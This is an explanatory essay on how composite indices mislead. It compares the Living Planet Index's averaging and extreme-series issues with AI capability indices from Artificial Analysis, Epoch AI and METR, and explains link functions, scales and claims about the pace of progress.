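# How composite indices of AI capability and risk can mislead

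## What these indices are and how they are calculated

A composite index, such as a stock-market index or a consumer price index, is one number computed from many separate measurements and usually followed over time. The Living Planet Index (LPI), which dates from 1998, is a composite index for wildlife that the conservation organisation WWF and the Zoological Society of London publish every two years. More recently, several organisations that test artificial intelligence have built indices to follow how capable AI models are becoming. The separate series that go into an index are its components. In the LPI, a component is a wildlife population. In most AI indices, it is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

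Ecologists have argued for years over how much of the decline in the Living Planet Index reflects falling animal populations and how much results from the way the index is calculated. The debate has focused on averages, weights, the starting year and a few extreme series, most of which have counterparts in AI indices. But the two kinds of index measure very different things, so whether the ecologists' findings apply to AI indices has to be checked separately for each of these issues.

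### The 73% figure

The vertebrate populations in the LPI shrank by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2022, according to WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026). A "population" here is one species in one defined place, so the elephants of South Africa and those of Tanzania count as two. WWF counts 35,803 populations of 5,790 species in the new index. Our World in Data's *Living Planet Index* (2022), an explainer last updated in October 2026, uses these counts in some passages but gives 34,836 populations of 5,495 species in another. The smaller numbers are from the previous edition, for which WWF (2024) used data up to 2020.

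The 73% is an average decline in wildlife populations, not the share of animals, populations or species lost. *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* (Ritchie, 2026) explains that the figure also doesn't show what share of them is declining or how many extinctions there have been. Newspapers have often misread such figures. The Guardian, for example, ran a headline saying that humanity had wiped out 60% of animal populations. In the 2026 data, 50% of populations are declining, 43% are growing and 7% are stable.

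Our World in Data uses two black rhino populations to show how an average change can differ from the change in total numbers. In 1980 Tanzania had 3,795 rhinos and Botswana had 30. By 2017 poaching had cut Tanzania's population to 160, while Botswana's had grown to 50. Together the two countries lost 3,615 of their 3,825 rhinos, or 95%. The LPI's kind of average gives equal weight to Tanzania's fall to 4% of its former size and Botswana's rise to 167%, so it produces a decline of 74%, which is neither country's change nor the share of rhinos lost.

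### From counts to an index

Published papers explain the principle of the LPI, but Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, found that the exact procedure was clear only from the computer code. They inspected the code in detail and describe the procedure as follows.

Few populations have a count for every year, so the software first fills the gaps. Where a population has six or more records it fits a smooth curve. Where there are fewer, or the curve fits badly, it draws straight lines between the logarithms of the known counts. It then computes a growth rate for each population and each pair of consecutive years:

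λ = log₁₀(N(t+1) / N(t))

N(t) is the size of the population in year t. A population that doubles has a λ of +0.30, one that halves has −0.30, and one that stays level has 0. A doubling and a halving therefore cancel exactly. λ does not depend on absolute size, so a herd that falls from 20 to 10 has the same λ as a shoal that falls from 20 million to 10 million.

The software then averages the λs for each year in stages. It first averages all the populations of one species within a large region, then the species within a group such as birds or mammals, the groups within the region, the regions within an ecosystem type, and finally the three ecosystem types (terrestrial, freshwater and marine). Groups and regions count in proportion to the number of species they contain, and the three ecosystem types count equally. The result is a single λ for the whole world in that year. Since an average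 of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean (the n-th root of the product of n numbers), the LPI consists of nested geometric means.

The last step joins the years together. The index starts at 1 in 1970, and each later value is the previous year's value multiplied by the average change:

I(t+1) = I(t) × 10^λ

A decline of 73% means that the index has fallen to 0.27 of its starting level. Because the changes compound, an average fall of about 2.5% a year for 52 years is enough to produce this. Readers can check the final stage of averaging against WWF's published results, which give declines of 85% for freshwater populations, 69% for terrestrial and 59% for marine. Those declines leave 0.15, 0.31 and 0.41 of the starting level, and the cube root of their product is 0.27.

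Chaining the years in this way has two consequences. The set of animals behind the index keeps changing, because each population enters the average only for the years its records span. Any change recorded in an early year also remains a factor in every later value. Toszogyova and colleagues argue that sparse early data, short records and zero counts make the decline look steeper than it is.

### Why AI researchers began to combine benchmarks

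A single benchmark tracks AI progress poorly over a long period, because very unequal models can get similar scores near 0% or 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. OpenAI's original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. OpenAI's much later o1 and o3 models would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning.

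A benchmark is saturated when top models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks saturate within years and some within months, and that test-makers then release harder ones. This leaves a series of short, overlapping records on different scales, and many pairs of models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that, before their work, nobody had a general way to compare GPT-2 with a model like Claude 3.7, and people judged long-run progress by a rough sense of how hard the latest tests were.

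### A weighted average

The simplest remedy is to give every model the same set of current tests and average the scores. The testing firm Artificial Analysis does this with its Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with a quarter of the weight on each category:

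index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₉s₉

Each s is a model's score on one evaluation and each w is that evaluation's weight. FrontierCode 2.0, in which models change open-source software, has a weight of 15%. GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long professional documents, has a weight of 5%. A gain of ten percentage points on FrontierCode 2.0 therefore adds 1.5 points to the index, and the same gain on GDP.pdf adds half a point.

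AA-Briefcase, also weighted at 15%, simulates office projects that last several weeks. Judges grade the work against a checklist and compare submissions in pairs, and Artificial Analysis turns the results into an Elo rating, as used in chess, rather than a percentage. To fit this into the average, the firm subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 at its medium setting, whose rating the firm fixed at 1,000, gets 0.25. The firm chose the 500 and the 2,000 and reserves the right to change them as models improve. The tests and their weights also change from one version of the index to the next.

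### Estimating ability and difficulty together

A plain average cannot compare models that took different tests. Schools and examination boards faced this problem long ago and addressed it with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and the tests' difficulty together, on one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI applies IRT to benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

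The method depends on overlap. Suppose that one group of models took benchmark A, another group took benchmark B, and a few took both. If those few did much worse on B, then B is the harder test, and a middling score on it is worth more than the same score on A. Placing scores from two tests on one scale by means of models or questions common to both is called linking. Epoch does it for all its benchmarks at once, with this equation:

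expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C. The expected score rises with C and is 50% when C equals D. α is the benchmark's slope, which statisticians also call its discrimination. It measures how sharply the score rises as a model's capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. The equation's S-shaped curve is the link function, which is assumed to connect capability on the hidden scale with the observed score.

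Epoch illustrates the slope with WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

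A model family that advances from 140 to 150 on the index gains 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Although the underlying improvement is the same, someone who watched only ARC-AGI would think progress was more than twice as fast as someone who watched only WeirdML would. The method is meant to remove such differences between tests from the trend, which is its main attraction for anyone interested in the pace of progress.

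Epoch's software estimates every C, D and α together from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. Epoch AI says the current index draws on 41 benchmarks. Most pairs of models and benchmarks have no score. Ho and colleagues, whose paper is the basis of the ECI, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible pairs. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, the part of the curve where a score is most informative.

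The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between them. Because the zero is arbitrary, scores of 150 and 130 don't mean that GPT-5 is "15% more capable", just as 15°C is not "50% hotter" than 10°C.

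### Difficulty in human time

The evaluation organisation METR measures task difficulty independently of the models, by how long tasks take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa and colleagues used 170 individual tasks as components, mostly in software, which take a person between one second and 30 hours. One is a three-second question about which file is a shell script, and another is an eight-hour job of speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. To set each task's length, they drew on more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals, 2,529 hours in total, and took the geometric mean of the successful times, except for 21 tasks where they relied on researchers' estimates. AI models then tried each task about eight times.

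For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve of the same S-shape as Epoch's:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's probability of success is one half. The logarithm of h corresponds to capability in Epoch's formula, and the logarithm of t corresponds to difficulty. But Epoch infers difficulty from how the models performed, whereas METR measures it by timing people. METR's formula also has a separate slope for each model, while Epoch's has one for each benchmark.

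GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over those years, the frontier, meaning the best result reached by any model up to a given date, doubled about every seven months. More recently, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

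The time horizon is as easy to misread as the 73%. It measures tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that models usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but when METR looked at its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it had always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, and contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code.

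### The case for a single number

None of the makers thinks a single number is a complete measure. They publish one for different reasons, so their calculations have to meet different requirements.

WWF conceived the Living Planet Index (LPI) in 1997, when there were very few global indicators of the state of nature. Its purpose was at first communication, and soon also policy. In *Past, present, and future of the Living Planet Index*, a review by people who run the index, Ledger, Loh and colleagues (2023) recall that it resonated with the public better than any other conservation message of its time. They liken it to a stock-market index for species. They also argue that it responds to year-to-year changes and works for a single country as well as for the planet, which suits governments that must report on biodiversity targets. The Convention on Biological Diversity has used it for that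 purpose, and the figure has come up in speeches to heads of state.

Artificial Analysis makes a narrower claim for its index, which it presents as a synthesis for comparing language models. It says the index is more useful for this than any other metric, but grants that it may not suit every use. The tests are mostly text-based and mostly in English. A customer choosing between two models this month needs little more than a fair ranking on sensible tasks, and it hardly matters to them whether a point on the index means the same as it did two years ago.

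Epoch and METR both want to follow progress across periods in which individual benchmarks saturate. Ho and colleagues concede that a single number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do, but they chose one for simplicity and to see whether it would be informative. Their best evidence that it is informative comes from METR's data. Their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the median was 62% for the individual benchmarks they could test in the same way. But a single number leaves out some of a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images.

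METR argues that hours of human work mean something to people who have never heard of any benchmark. Kwa and colleagues add that many AI developers have committed to safety measures that depend on what their models can do, and therefore need measurements that hold up over time.

### Spurious trends

A spurious trend is a rise, fall or change of pace in an index that comes from how the index is built and not from the thing it measures. It can mislead people who read the index for its direction and speed. WWF's headline figure for the LPI, for example, was an average decline of 69% in 2022 and 73% in 2024. Ritchie explains that almost none of this four-point change happened in those two years; the whole line had moved because the populations in the index had changed. Similarly, when METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89,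 probably because the new tasks differed slightly in difficulty. METR considers the new set an improvement, so the older estimate may well have been the less accurate one.

A trend in an index can be partly spurious and partly real, so finding the spurious part does not show that nothing has happened. Toszogyova and colleagues believe that the LPI overstates the decline in its data, but they also warn that the true losses could be larger than a corrected index would show, since many populations may have vanished without anyone counting them.

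Wildlife and AI indices differ most clearly in where their components come from. Populations of vipers or tuna exist whether or not anyone includes them in an index. Ecologists choose which populations to count, sometimes favouring protected areas and sometimes threatened species, but they don't create the populations. People create benchmarks, and usually design them to be hard for the models of the day. Kwa and colleagues point out that the questions in two well-known tests, HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, were filtered against the best language models then available. Artificial Analysis likewise includes only the 40 hardest of the 70 problems in the physics benchmark CritPt in its index. Scores on a new benchmark therefore tend to start low by design, with much more room to rise than to fall.

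## How the choice of average and scale shapes a trend

Two people can start from the same counts, make no mistakes, and still report different trends because they averaged the changes differently or measured them on different scales. Arguments about wildlife trends have mostly been over the average, but for AI they are mostly over the scale, because capability can't be counted as animals can.

### Three averages of two rhino populations

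In the black rhino example, Tanzania's population fell to 0.042 times its former size, while Botswana's grew to 1.667 times. Our World in Data also calculates the ordinary average of these two changes, a decline of only 15%, compared with the 74% average decline and the 95% loss of animals.

| Method | Calculation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of rhinos | (160 + 50) / (3,795 + 30) = 0.055 | −95% |
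| Arithmetic mean of the ratios | (0.042 + 1.667) / 2 = 0.854 | −15% |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | √(0.042 × 1.667) = 0.265 | −74% |

The total, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean are all averages of the same two ratios. The total gives Tanzania 99% of the weight because Tanzania had 99% of the rhinos. The two means give each country half the weight, but differ in how much a rise in one country offsets a fall in the other. In the arithmetic mean, Botswana's gain of 67 percentage points offsets 67 of the 96 points that Tanzania lost. The geometric mean depends only on the factor by which each population changed, so Botswana's growth by a factor of 1.7 offsets very little of Tanzania's decline by a factor of 24.

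An index that chains years together has a good reason to use the geometric mean. Suppose that one population doubles while another halves, and that a year later both return to their old sizes. The arithmetic mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, so an index built on it rises by 25% in the first year. In the second year the two ratios are swapped, so the index rises by another 25%, to 1.56 times its starting value, even though both populations are back to their original sizes. The geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 0.5, which is 1, so an index built on it stays flat in both years.

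The LPI's logarithms produce the same result because they turn multiplication into addition, so reversing a change subtracts what the change added. With the rhino figures in reverse order, the geometric mean shows a 3.8-fold rise, which undoes the 74% decline. The arithmetic mean shows a 12-fold rise, although a 17% rise would undo its 15% decline.

### Does the geometric mean create a decline?

Because the LPI averages multiples, gains and losses of equal numbers of animals do not cancel. If one population grows from 100 animals to 150 and another shrinks from 100 to 50, the total is still 200, but the geometric mean of 1.5 and 0.5 is 0.87, so the index falls by 13%. Puurtinen and colleagues objected for this reason that the LPI does not measure abundance. As Toszogyova and colleagues summarise the objection, geometric averaging suits successive years of a single population, where each year's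 size depends on the last, but the LPI applies it across separate populations in the same year.

Buschke, Hagan and colleagues (2021), in *Random population fluctuations bias the Living Planet Index*, asked how much of a decline this could produce by chance. If one population of N animals gains Δ and another loses Δ, their sizes change by factors of (N + Δ)/N and (N − Δ)/N. The product of these factors is 1 − Δ²/N², which is always below 1. With two animals gained or lost, it is 0.96 for populations of 10 and 0.9996 for populations of 100, so the effect matters mainly for small populations.

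They then simulated sets of 500 populations that each gained or lost about two animals a year at random. Average population size stayed level over 50 years, yet the LPI fell by as much as 8%. For small populations with larger swings, it fell by up to 40%.

The effect was much smaller when Buschke and colleagues gave the simulated populations the starting sizes of the 15,348 real ones in the public database. Random fluctuations of 1% a year lowered the index by 0.2%, those of 3% by 1.5%, and those of 5% by 4.9%. Earlier research had put typical fluctuations at 2% to 3% a year. The real index, calculated from the same public data, had fallen by 64%. Buschke and colleagues concluded that chance could not explain the decline, though they favored comparing the LPI with a gently falling line instead of a flat one.

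Their better-known figure, an exaggeration of 9.6%, comes from a different experiment. They kept the first and last count of every real population and shuffled the order of the changes between them 100 times. Shuffling should make no difference, because a population's yearly ratios multiply to its last count divided by its first in any order. But the index for 2016 averaged 0.46 on the shuffled data against 0.36 on the real data, a gap of about ten percentage points of the 1970 level. Buschke and colleagues attribute the gap to the smooth curves that the software fits to longer records, which estimate the start and end of a noisy series poorly. The geometric mean is not the cause. The error made the decline look 23.2% too steep on land and 19.6% too shallow at sea.

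Toszogyova and colleagues also criticize the LPI, but they reject the argument from simulated fluctuations. When populations gain or lose a few animals at random, some become large and many become rare. Since a population that reaches zero cannot recover, all of them would eventually die out, so an index of relative change should fall. In the researchers' own simulations, the LPI stayed level when populations fluctuated around a stable size, and also when they drifted but were as likely to grow by a given factor as to shrink by it.

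The two teams mean different things by "stable". Buschke and colleagues mean that the average number of animals stays level, while Toszogyova and colleagues mean that the spread of population sizes, or the balance between proportional increases and decreases, stays level. Choosing the right kind of random fluctuation can make either average look biased. If every population is equally likely to double or halve at each step, the LPI stays flat while the expected number of animals rises by 25% per step. Which kind of fluctuation is more realistic depends on its source. Buschke and colleagues note that a good or bad year for the environment multiplies births and deaths, whereas luck in individual births and deaths, or mistakes in counting, add to or subtract from the count.

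Puurtinen and colleagues are therefore right about what the LPI measures, but this does not make it a faulty measure of relative change. The smoothing error remains a problem, because the reply about drifting populations does not address it. A narrower version of the argument about chance also still holds. Toszogyova and colleagues give the example of a stable population of three animals that surveyors count twice in each of two periods. Miscounting makes the population appear to rise from 3 to 5 in one period and fall from 3 to 1 in the other. The errors are the same size, but the geometric mean of 5/3 and 1/3 is about 0.75, so a population that never changed contributes a 25% decline. Such errors even out in a long series, but a series of two counts has no later counts to correct them.

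The scale also partly explains why the LPI disagrees with studies of similar data that found gains and losses in balance. The LPI uses logarithms, but Buschke and colleagues point out that some of those studies used square roots or rescaled each population to run from 0 to 1. On a square-root scale, a rise from 100 to 200 is a gain of 4.1 and a fall from 100 to 50 is a loss of 2.9, so growing populations more easily offset shrinking ones.

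Even the axis of a chart can make a steady trend seem to change pace. A steady decline of 2.5% a year takes 2.5 points off an index that starts at 100, but only about 0.7 points a year once the index is near 27. The decline therefore seems to slow on an ordinary axis, while on a logarithmic axis it is a straight line.

### What a test score leaves open

Ecologists can at least agree on the raw quantity. A count of rhinos is on a ratio scale, which means that it has a true zero and that 200 rhinos are twice as many as 100. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has no true zero, but equal differences represent equal amounts, so it can show how fast something is changing. An ordinal scale gives only the order, like finishing places in a race.

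Benchmark scores look like a ratio scale, since 60% of the questions is twice 30%, but readers usually want to know about the ability behind the score. Lewis (2026) gives the example of a maths test in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. If one person gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to conclude that they are 50% better.

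A link function fills this gap by assumption. Under the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses for the ECI, these three gains on a benchmark all stand for the same gain in capability:

- from 50% to 73%
- from 73% to 88%
- from 88% to 95%

The reason is that the logistic curve works with odds, the ratio of successes to failures. At 50% the odds are 1. At 73% they are 2.7, at 88% they are 7.4 and at 95% they are 20, so each step multiplies them by 2.7. Multiplying the odds by a given number always counts as the same step in capability, just as multiplying a population by a given number always counts as the same step in the LPI, because both use a logarithm. But in a plain average of scores, like the one in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, going from 50% to 73% adds 23 points, while going from 88% to 95% adds 7.

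Other S-shaped curves, though similar, give different intervals. The table sets the step from 50% to 73% equal to 1 and shows the size of the next two steps under four assumptions. It uses the unrounded scores of 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%.

| Link function | 50% to 73% | 73% to 88% | 88% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normal (the bell curve's cumulative form) | 1 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
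| Straight line | 1 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Cauchy (approaches 0% and 100% very slowly) | 1 | 1.9 | 4.6 |

If a model family took a year for each step, the same scores would show steady progress under the logistic curve, a slowdown under the straight line and a speed-up under the Cauchy curve.

Data can sometimes show which curve fits better. Lewis recalls that chess ratings switched from the normal curve to the logistic because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted. AI benchmark scores are less useful for choosing a curve because they are noisy near 0% and 100%, where the curves differ most. When Ho and colleagues compared the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at both ends, the two fitted almost equally well. The logistic accounted for 86.4% of the variation and the cut-off line for 86.8%.

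Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem for the ECI as a whole. It can change the relative size of two neighbouring gaps between models, but the broad picture stays much the same. The assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, differing only in position and steepness, is more serious. This assumption lets Epoch's software distinguish faster progress from a change in the tests. Without it, the scores would determine only the order of the models, and any stretching of the scale that kept this order would fit the scores equally well.

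### The link function in METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon also depends on a link function, and METR (2026) tested how much by refitting the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with eleven other methods, including a Cauchy curve and a simple rolling average. The model's official horizon was 11 hours and 59 minutes. Across reasonable methods, it varied by a factor of about 1.5, and the horizon at an 80% success rate by a factor of 2. Most other models' horizons varied less. Opus 4.6 was near the limit of the available tasks, none of which was longer than 30 hours, so the data only weakly constrained the upper end of its curve.

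METR found that the logistic curve fits very easy tasks badly because it predicts near-certain success on them, while models sometimes fail. Those failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. To demonstrate this, METR edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the edited results were strictly better than the real ones, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

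METR also tested which methods best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, which suggests that METR's practice of fitting a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. The alternatives generally lowered the latest horizon estimates but kept them within METR's wide margins of error. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

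### Why one chart is straight and the other explodes

The ECI rises in close to a straight line, while the time horizon grows exponentially, so the two seem to show AI progressing at different speeds. Lewis argues that they show essentially the same trend on different axes.

Epoch AI provides the conversion. When it launched the ECI, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that holds, a model that gains G points on the ECI multiplies its horizon by

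2^(G/5)

Each 10-point rise in the ECI corresponds to a time horizon four times as long, so a 20-point rise corresponds to one 16 times as long. A steady rise in the ECI therefore appears as exponential growth in the time horizon.

The connection comes from the formulas as well as from the data. In METR's equation, capability is represented by the logarithm of the horizon. Lewis also plotted this logarithm against the percentage of METR's tasks that each model completed, and found a nearly straight line, with each doubling of the horizon corresponding to about six percentage points. This is common when every test-taker takes the same test, because the number of correct answers then contains almost all the information about ability. If METR had published the percentages instead, its chart would have looked about as straight as Epoch's.

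The exponential trend still has empirical support. METR timed people independently of the models, so the link between scores and the logarithm of human time is a finding that could have turned out otherwise, as Lewis acknowledges. METR reports that an exponential trend fits the horizons of models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line does. The dispute is over whether an hour of human task time is a suitable unit of capability.

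Lewis tests the idea on two consecutive Claude models. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes, a gain of 426 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the update is 1.3 doublings, about a tenth of the roughly 13 doublings from GPT-2's two-second horizon to Opus 4.5. By Epoch's rule of thumb, it would be worth between six and seven ECI points, or a third of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

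The exact figures depend on the tasks and success rate used. Using only tasks whose details had never been public, METR obtained 431 minutes for Opus 4.6. If the figure for Opus 4.5 stayed near 293, the gain would be 138 minutes and no longer exceed all earlier progress. Lewis notes that at the 80% success rate, too, the gain was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the argument doesn't depend on this pair of models. On any exponential curve, each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it, so a reader who treats hours as units of capability has to accept that the latest doubling always adds as much capability as all earlier progress in AI.

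Lewis allows that human intuition could be at fault, since our ears and eyes also compress large differences in sound and light. But Lewis prefers the explanation that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them. A steady improvement in ability would then shorten task times by a constant factor, and a steadily improving AI would master tasks whose human times kept doubling. Human response times in psychological tests do tend to vary by multiples. So do METR's timings, with 80% of individual attempts within a factor of about three of its estimate of a task's true length. This makes a logarithmic scale plausible for capability, though it does not prove that equal steps on the scale are equal gains in capability.

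### Epoch's case for a linear reading

Epoch AI says in its FAQ that the scale of its index, the ECI, is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It grants that other things people care about, such as the time horizon, may not be linear in ECI points, but it holds that a change in the ECI's slope indicates faster or slower progress.

The claim is correct in one sense: within Epoch's model, equal ECI gains multiply the expected odds of success on any one benchmark by the same factor, whatever the starting score. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a gain of ten points multiplies the odds by about eight, whether the AI system starts at 100 or at 140. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, the same gain multiplies them by a little over two.

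The choice of scale changes how progress appears. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's Llama 2-13B scores 34% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, its larger Llama 2-70B scores 70%, and OpenAI's original GPT-4 scores 92%. The gaps between successive models are 36 and 22 percentage points, but in ECI points they are 11 and 9, which are much closer to equal.

It is harder to justify treating gaps that represent equal odds as equally impressive. Ho and colleagues estimated that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have been double the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people had found it less impressive. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change less striking, or that sparse data made the estimates for early models unreliable. Lewis argues that the sizes of the gaps come from the modelling assumptions, so there was no reason to expect them to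 match people's impressions.

Lewis doubts that a better statistical model would solve this. If every benchmark had the same slope, a given gain in capability would multiply the odds of success by the same factor on all of them, and the scale would have a clear meaning. But it would still measure how well models answer benchmark questions, and doubling the odds of answering a maths question correctly need not correspond to any fixed increase in mathematical ability.

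### Claims about order and claims about pace

Scores can show which of two models is more capable as long as they generally rise with the ability they are supposed to reflect. Stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others does not change the ranking, but it can change whether progress appears to be speeding up, or whether a new model appears to be a bigger leap than the last. Those claims depend on the size of the gaps between scores, and so does Epoch AI's finding that several measures accelerated in 2024. Saying that one model is twice as capable as another requires both meaningful gaps and a true zero, meaning a score that represents no ability at all.

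Ranks can put models in the right order, but they are a bad measure of how fast AI is improving. Lewis imagines a company with an unreleased model far ahead of all others. Releasing it in one go raises the top rank by one, but reaching the same level through 100 small upgrades raises it by 100, and AI seems to be advancing at record speed. Across models, rank order has a correlation of about 0.97 with the ECI. That is reassuring about the broad picture, but it also shows that a number can follow the ECI closely and still be useless for measuring speed.

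The choice of scale can even change which model ranks higher on a composite index. Suppose model A scores 50% and 95% on two benchmarks, and model B scores 70% and 80%. B has the higher average, 75% against 72.5%. If the index-maker averages the logarithms of the odds instead, A ranks higher, because a score near 100% counts for more on that scale. The models rank the same way on each benchmark under both scales, and the order changes only when the scores are combined. If A had beaten B on both benchmarks, it would have led on any scale. Similarly, everyone agrees that Tanzania's rhino population fell and Botswana's rose, but the average depends on how much of one change it takes to offset the other.

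Small differences in rank can also be noise. METR (2026) puts the usual margin of error on a time horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and somewhat less when comparing two models. METR sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

Claims about pace are better supported when they use the units that were measured. "The time horizon on METR's tasks doubled in seven months" describes software tasks and the people who were timed on them, and whether it is true doesn't depend on the true scale of capability. To say that "AI became twice as capable in seven months", one must also assume that capability is proportional to the time horizon in hours, and the comparison of Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 is a good reason to doubt that.

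## When a few extreme series drive the whole index

A single component can dominate an average of many. Our World in Data gives an example with ten populations, nine of which stay the same size while one falls by 99%. The arithmetic mean of the ten changes is a decline of 10%. The geometric mean, which the LPI uses, is

(1⁹ × 0.01)^(1/10) = 0.63

This is a decline of 37%, even though nine of the ten populations have not changed at all.

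A geometric mean also sets no limit on how much one population can contribute. If the tenth population fell by 99.99% instead of 99%, the arithmetic mean would barely change, but the geometric mean would fall by 60%. Offsetting the 99% fall would take a hundredfold rise in another population, or rises of 1% in about 460 others.

### A few collapses or a general decline?

In 2020, Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues asked in *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines* whether a few such collapses explained the LPI's average decline, then more than 50% since 1970. The index can be exactly the same whether most populations are shrinking, which they call the "catastrophic declines" hypothesis, or most are holding steady while a few collapse, which they call "clustered declines". The six researchers included an insider, Robin Freeman, who works at the Zoological Society of London and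 is also an author of WWF's 2026 report.

They first ranked 14,700 populations by trend and deleted those that had declined most, one after another. Removing 354 populations, or 2.4%, turned the loss of more than 50% into slight growth. Removing the 2.4% that had grown fastest instead deepened the decline to 71%.

Their main analysis keeps all the data and uses a mixture model, which estimates whether a set of numbers comes from one group or from several. It starts from the yearly growth of each population:

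ln(N(t+1) / N(t)) = μ + random fluctuation

Here μ is the population's own long-run trend. In the simplest version, the trends of all populations in a system follow one bell curve, centred on zero if there is no overall change. The LPI has 57 systems, each a combination of habitat, region and animal group, such as the freshwater birds of the Indo-Pacific. The other versions add a bell curve for extreme declines, one for extreme increases, or both. For each system, Leung and colleagues chose the version that scored best on a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. Populations with few counts have less influence on the estimates, because their trends are less certain.

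| Group | Share of populations | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme declines | about 1% | −98% |
| All others | 98.6% | −0.035% |
| Extreme increases | about 0.4% | 33-fold growth |

The extreme declines occurred in 16 systems. The extreme increases occurred in seven, according to the paper's abstract, or eight, according to its main text. The average trend among the remaining populations would amount to a loss of only 1.7% over 50 years.

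Just 1% of populations can matter this much because they decline so fast. If 1% of populations fall by 98% in a year and the rest stay level, the geometric mean falls by nearly 4%. An index that falls by just 1.5% a year halves within 50 years.

The other 98.6% of populations showed no average trend, but some groups of them were still changing. Ordinary populations were declining strongly and with high certainty in three Indo-Pacific systems: freshwater mammals, freshwater birds and land birds. Seven more systems showed strong but less certain declines, and seven were growing with high certainty, six of them in temperate regions. The ten declining systems held about a fifth of the world's vertebrate populations but 61% of the strong declines.

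### Removing both extremes

The deletion test has a weakness, since removing the worst results from any varied set improves its average. If five populations double and five halve, for example, deleting one that halved changes the average from no growth to 8% growth.

Murali, de Oliveira Caetano and colleagues (2022), in *Emphasizing declining populations in the Living Planet Report*, therefore removed the most extreme populations from both ends. In a newer version of the database with 21,639 populations, deleting the worst 3.1% again turned the decline into growth. But deleting the worst 1.55% and the best 1.55% only reduced the decline from 67% to 65%. They had to remove 43.3% of all populations, half from each end, before the decline disappeared. They concluded that the original analysis misrepresented the overall trend.

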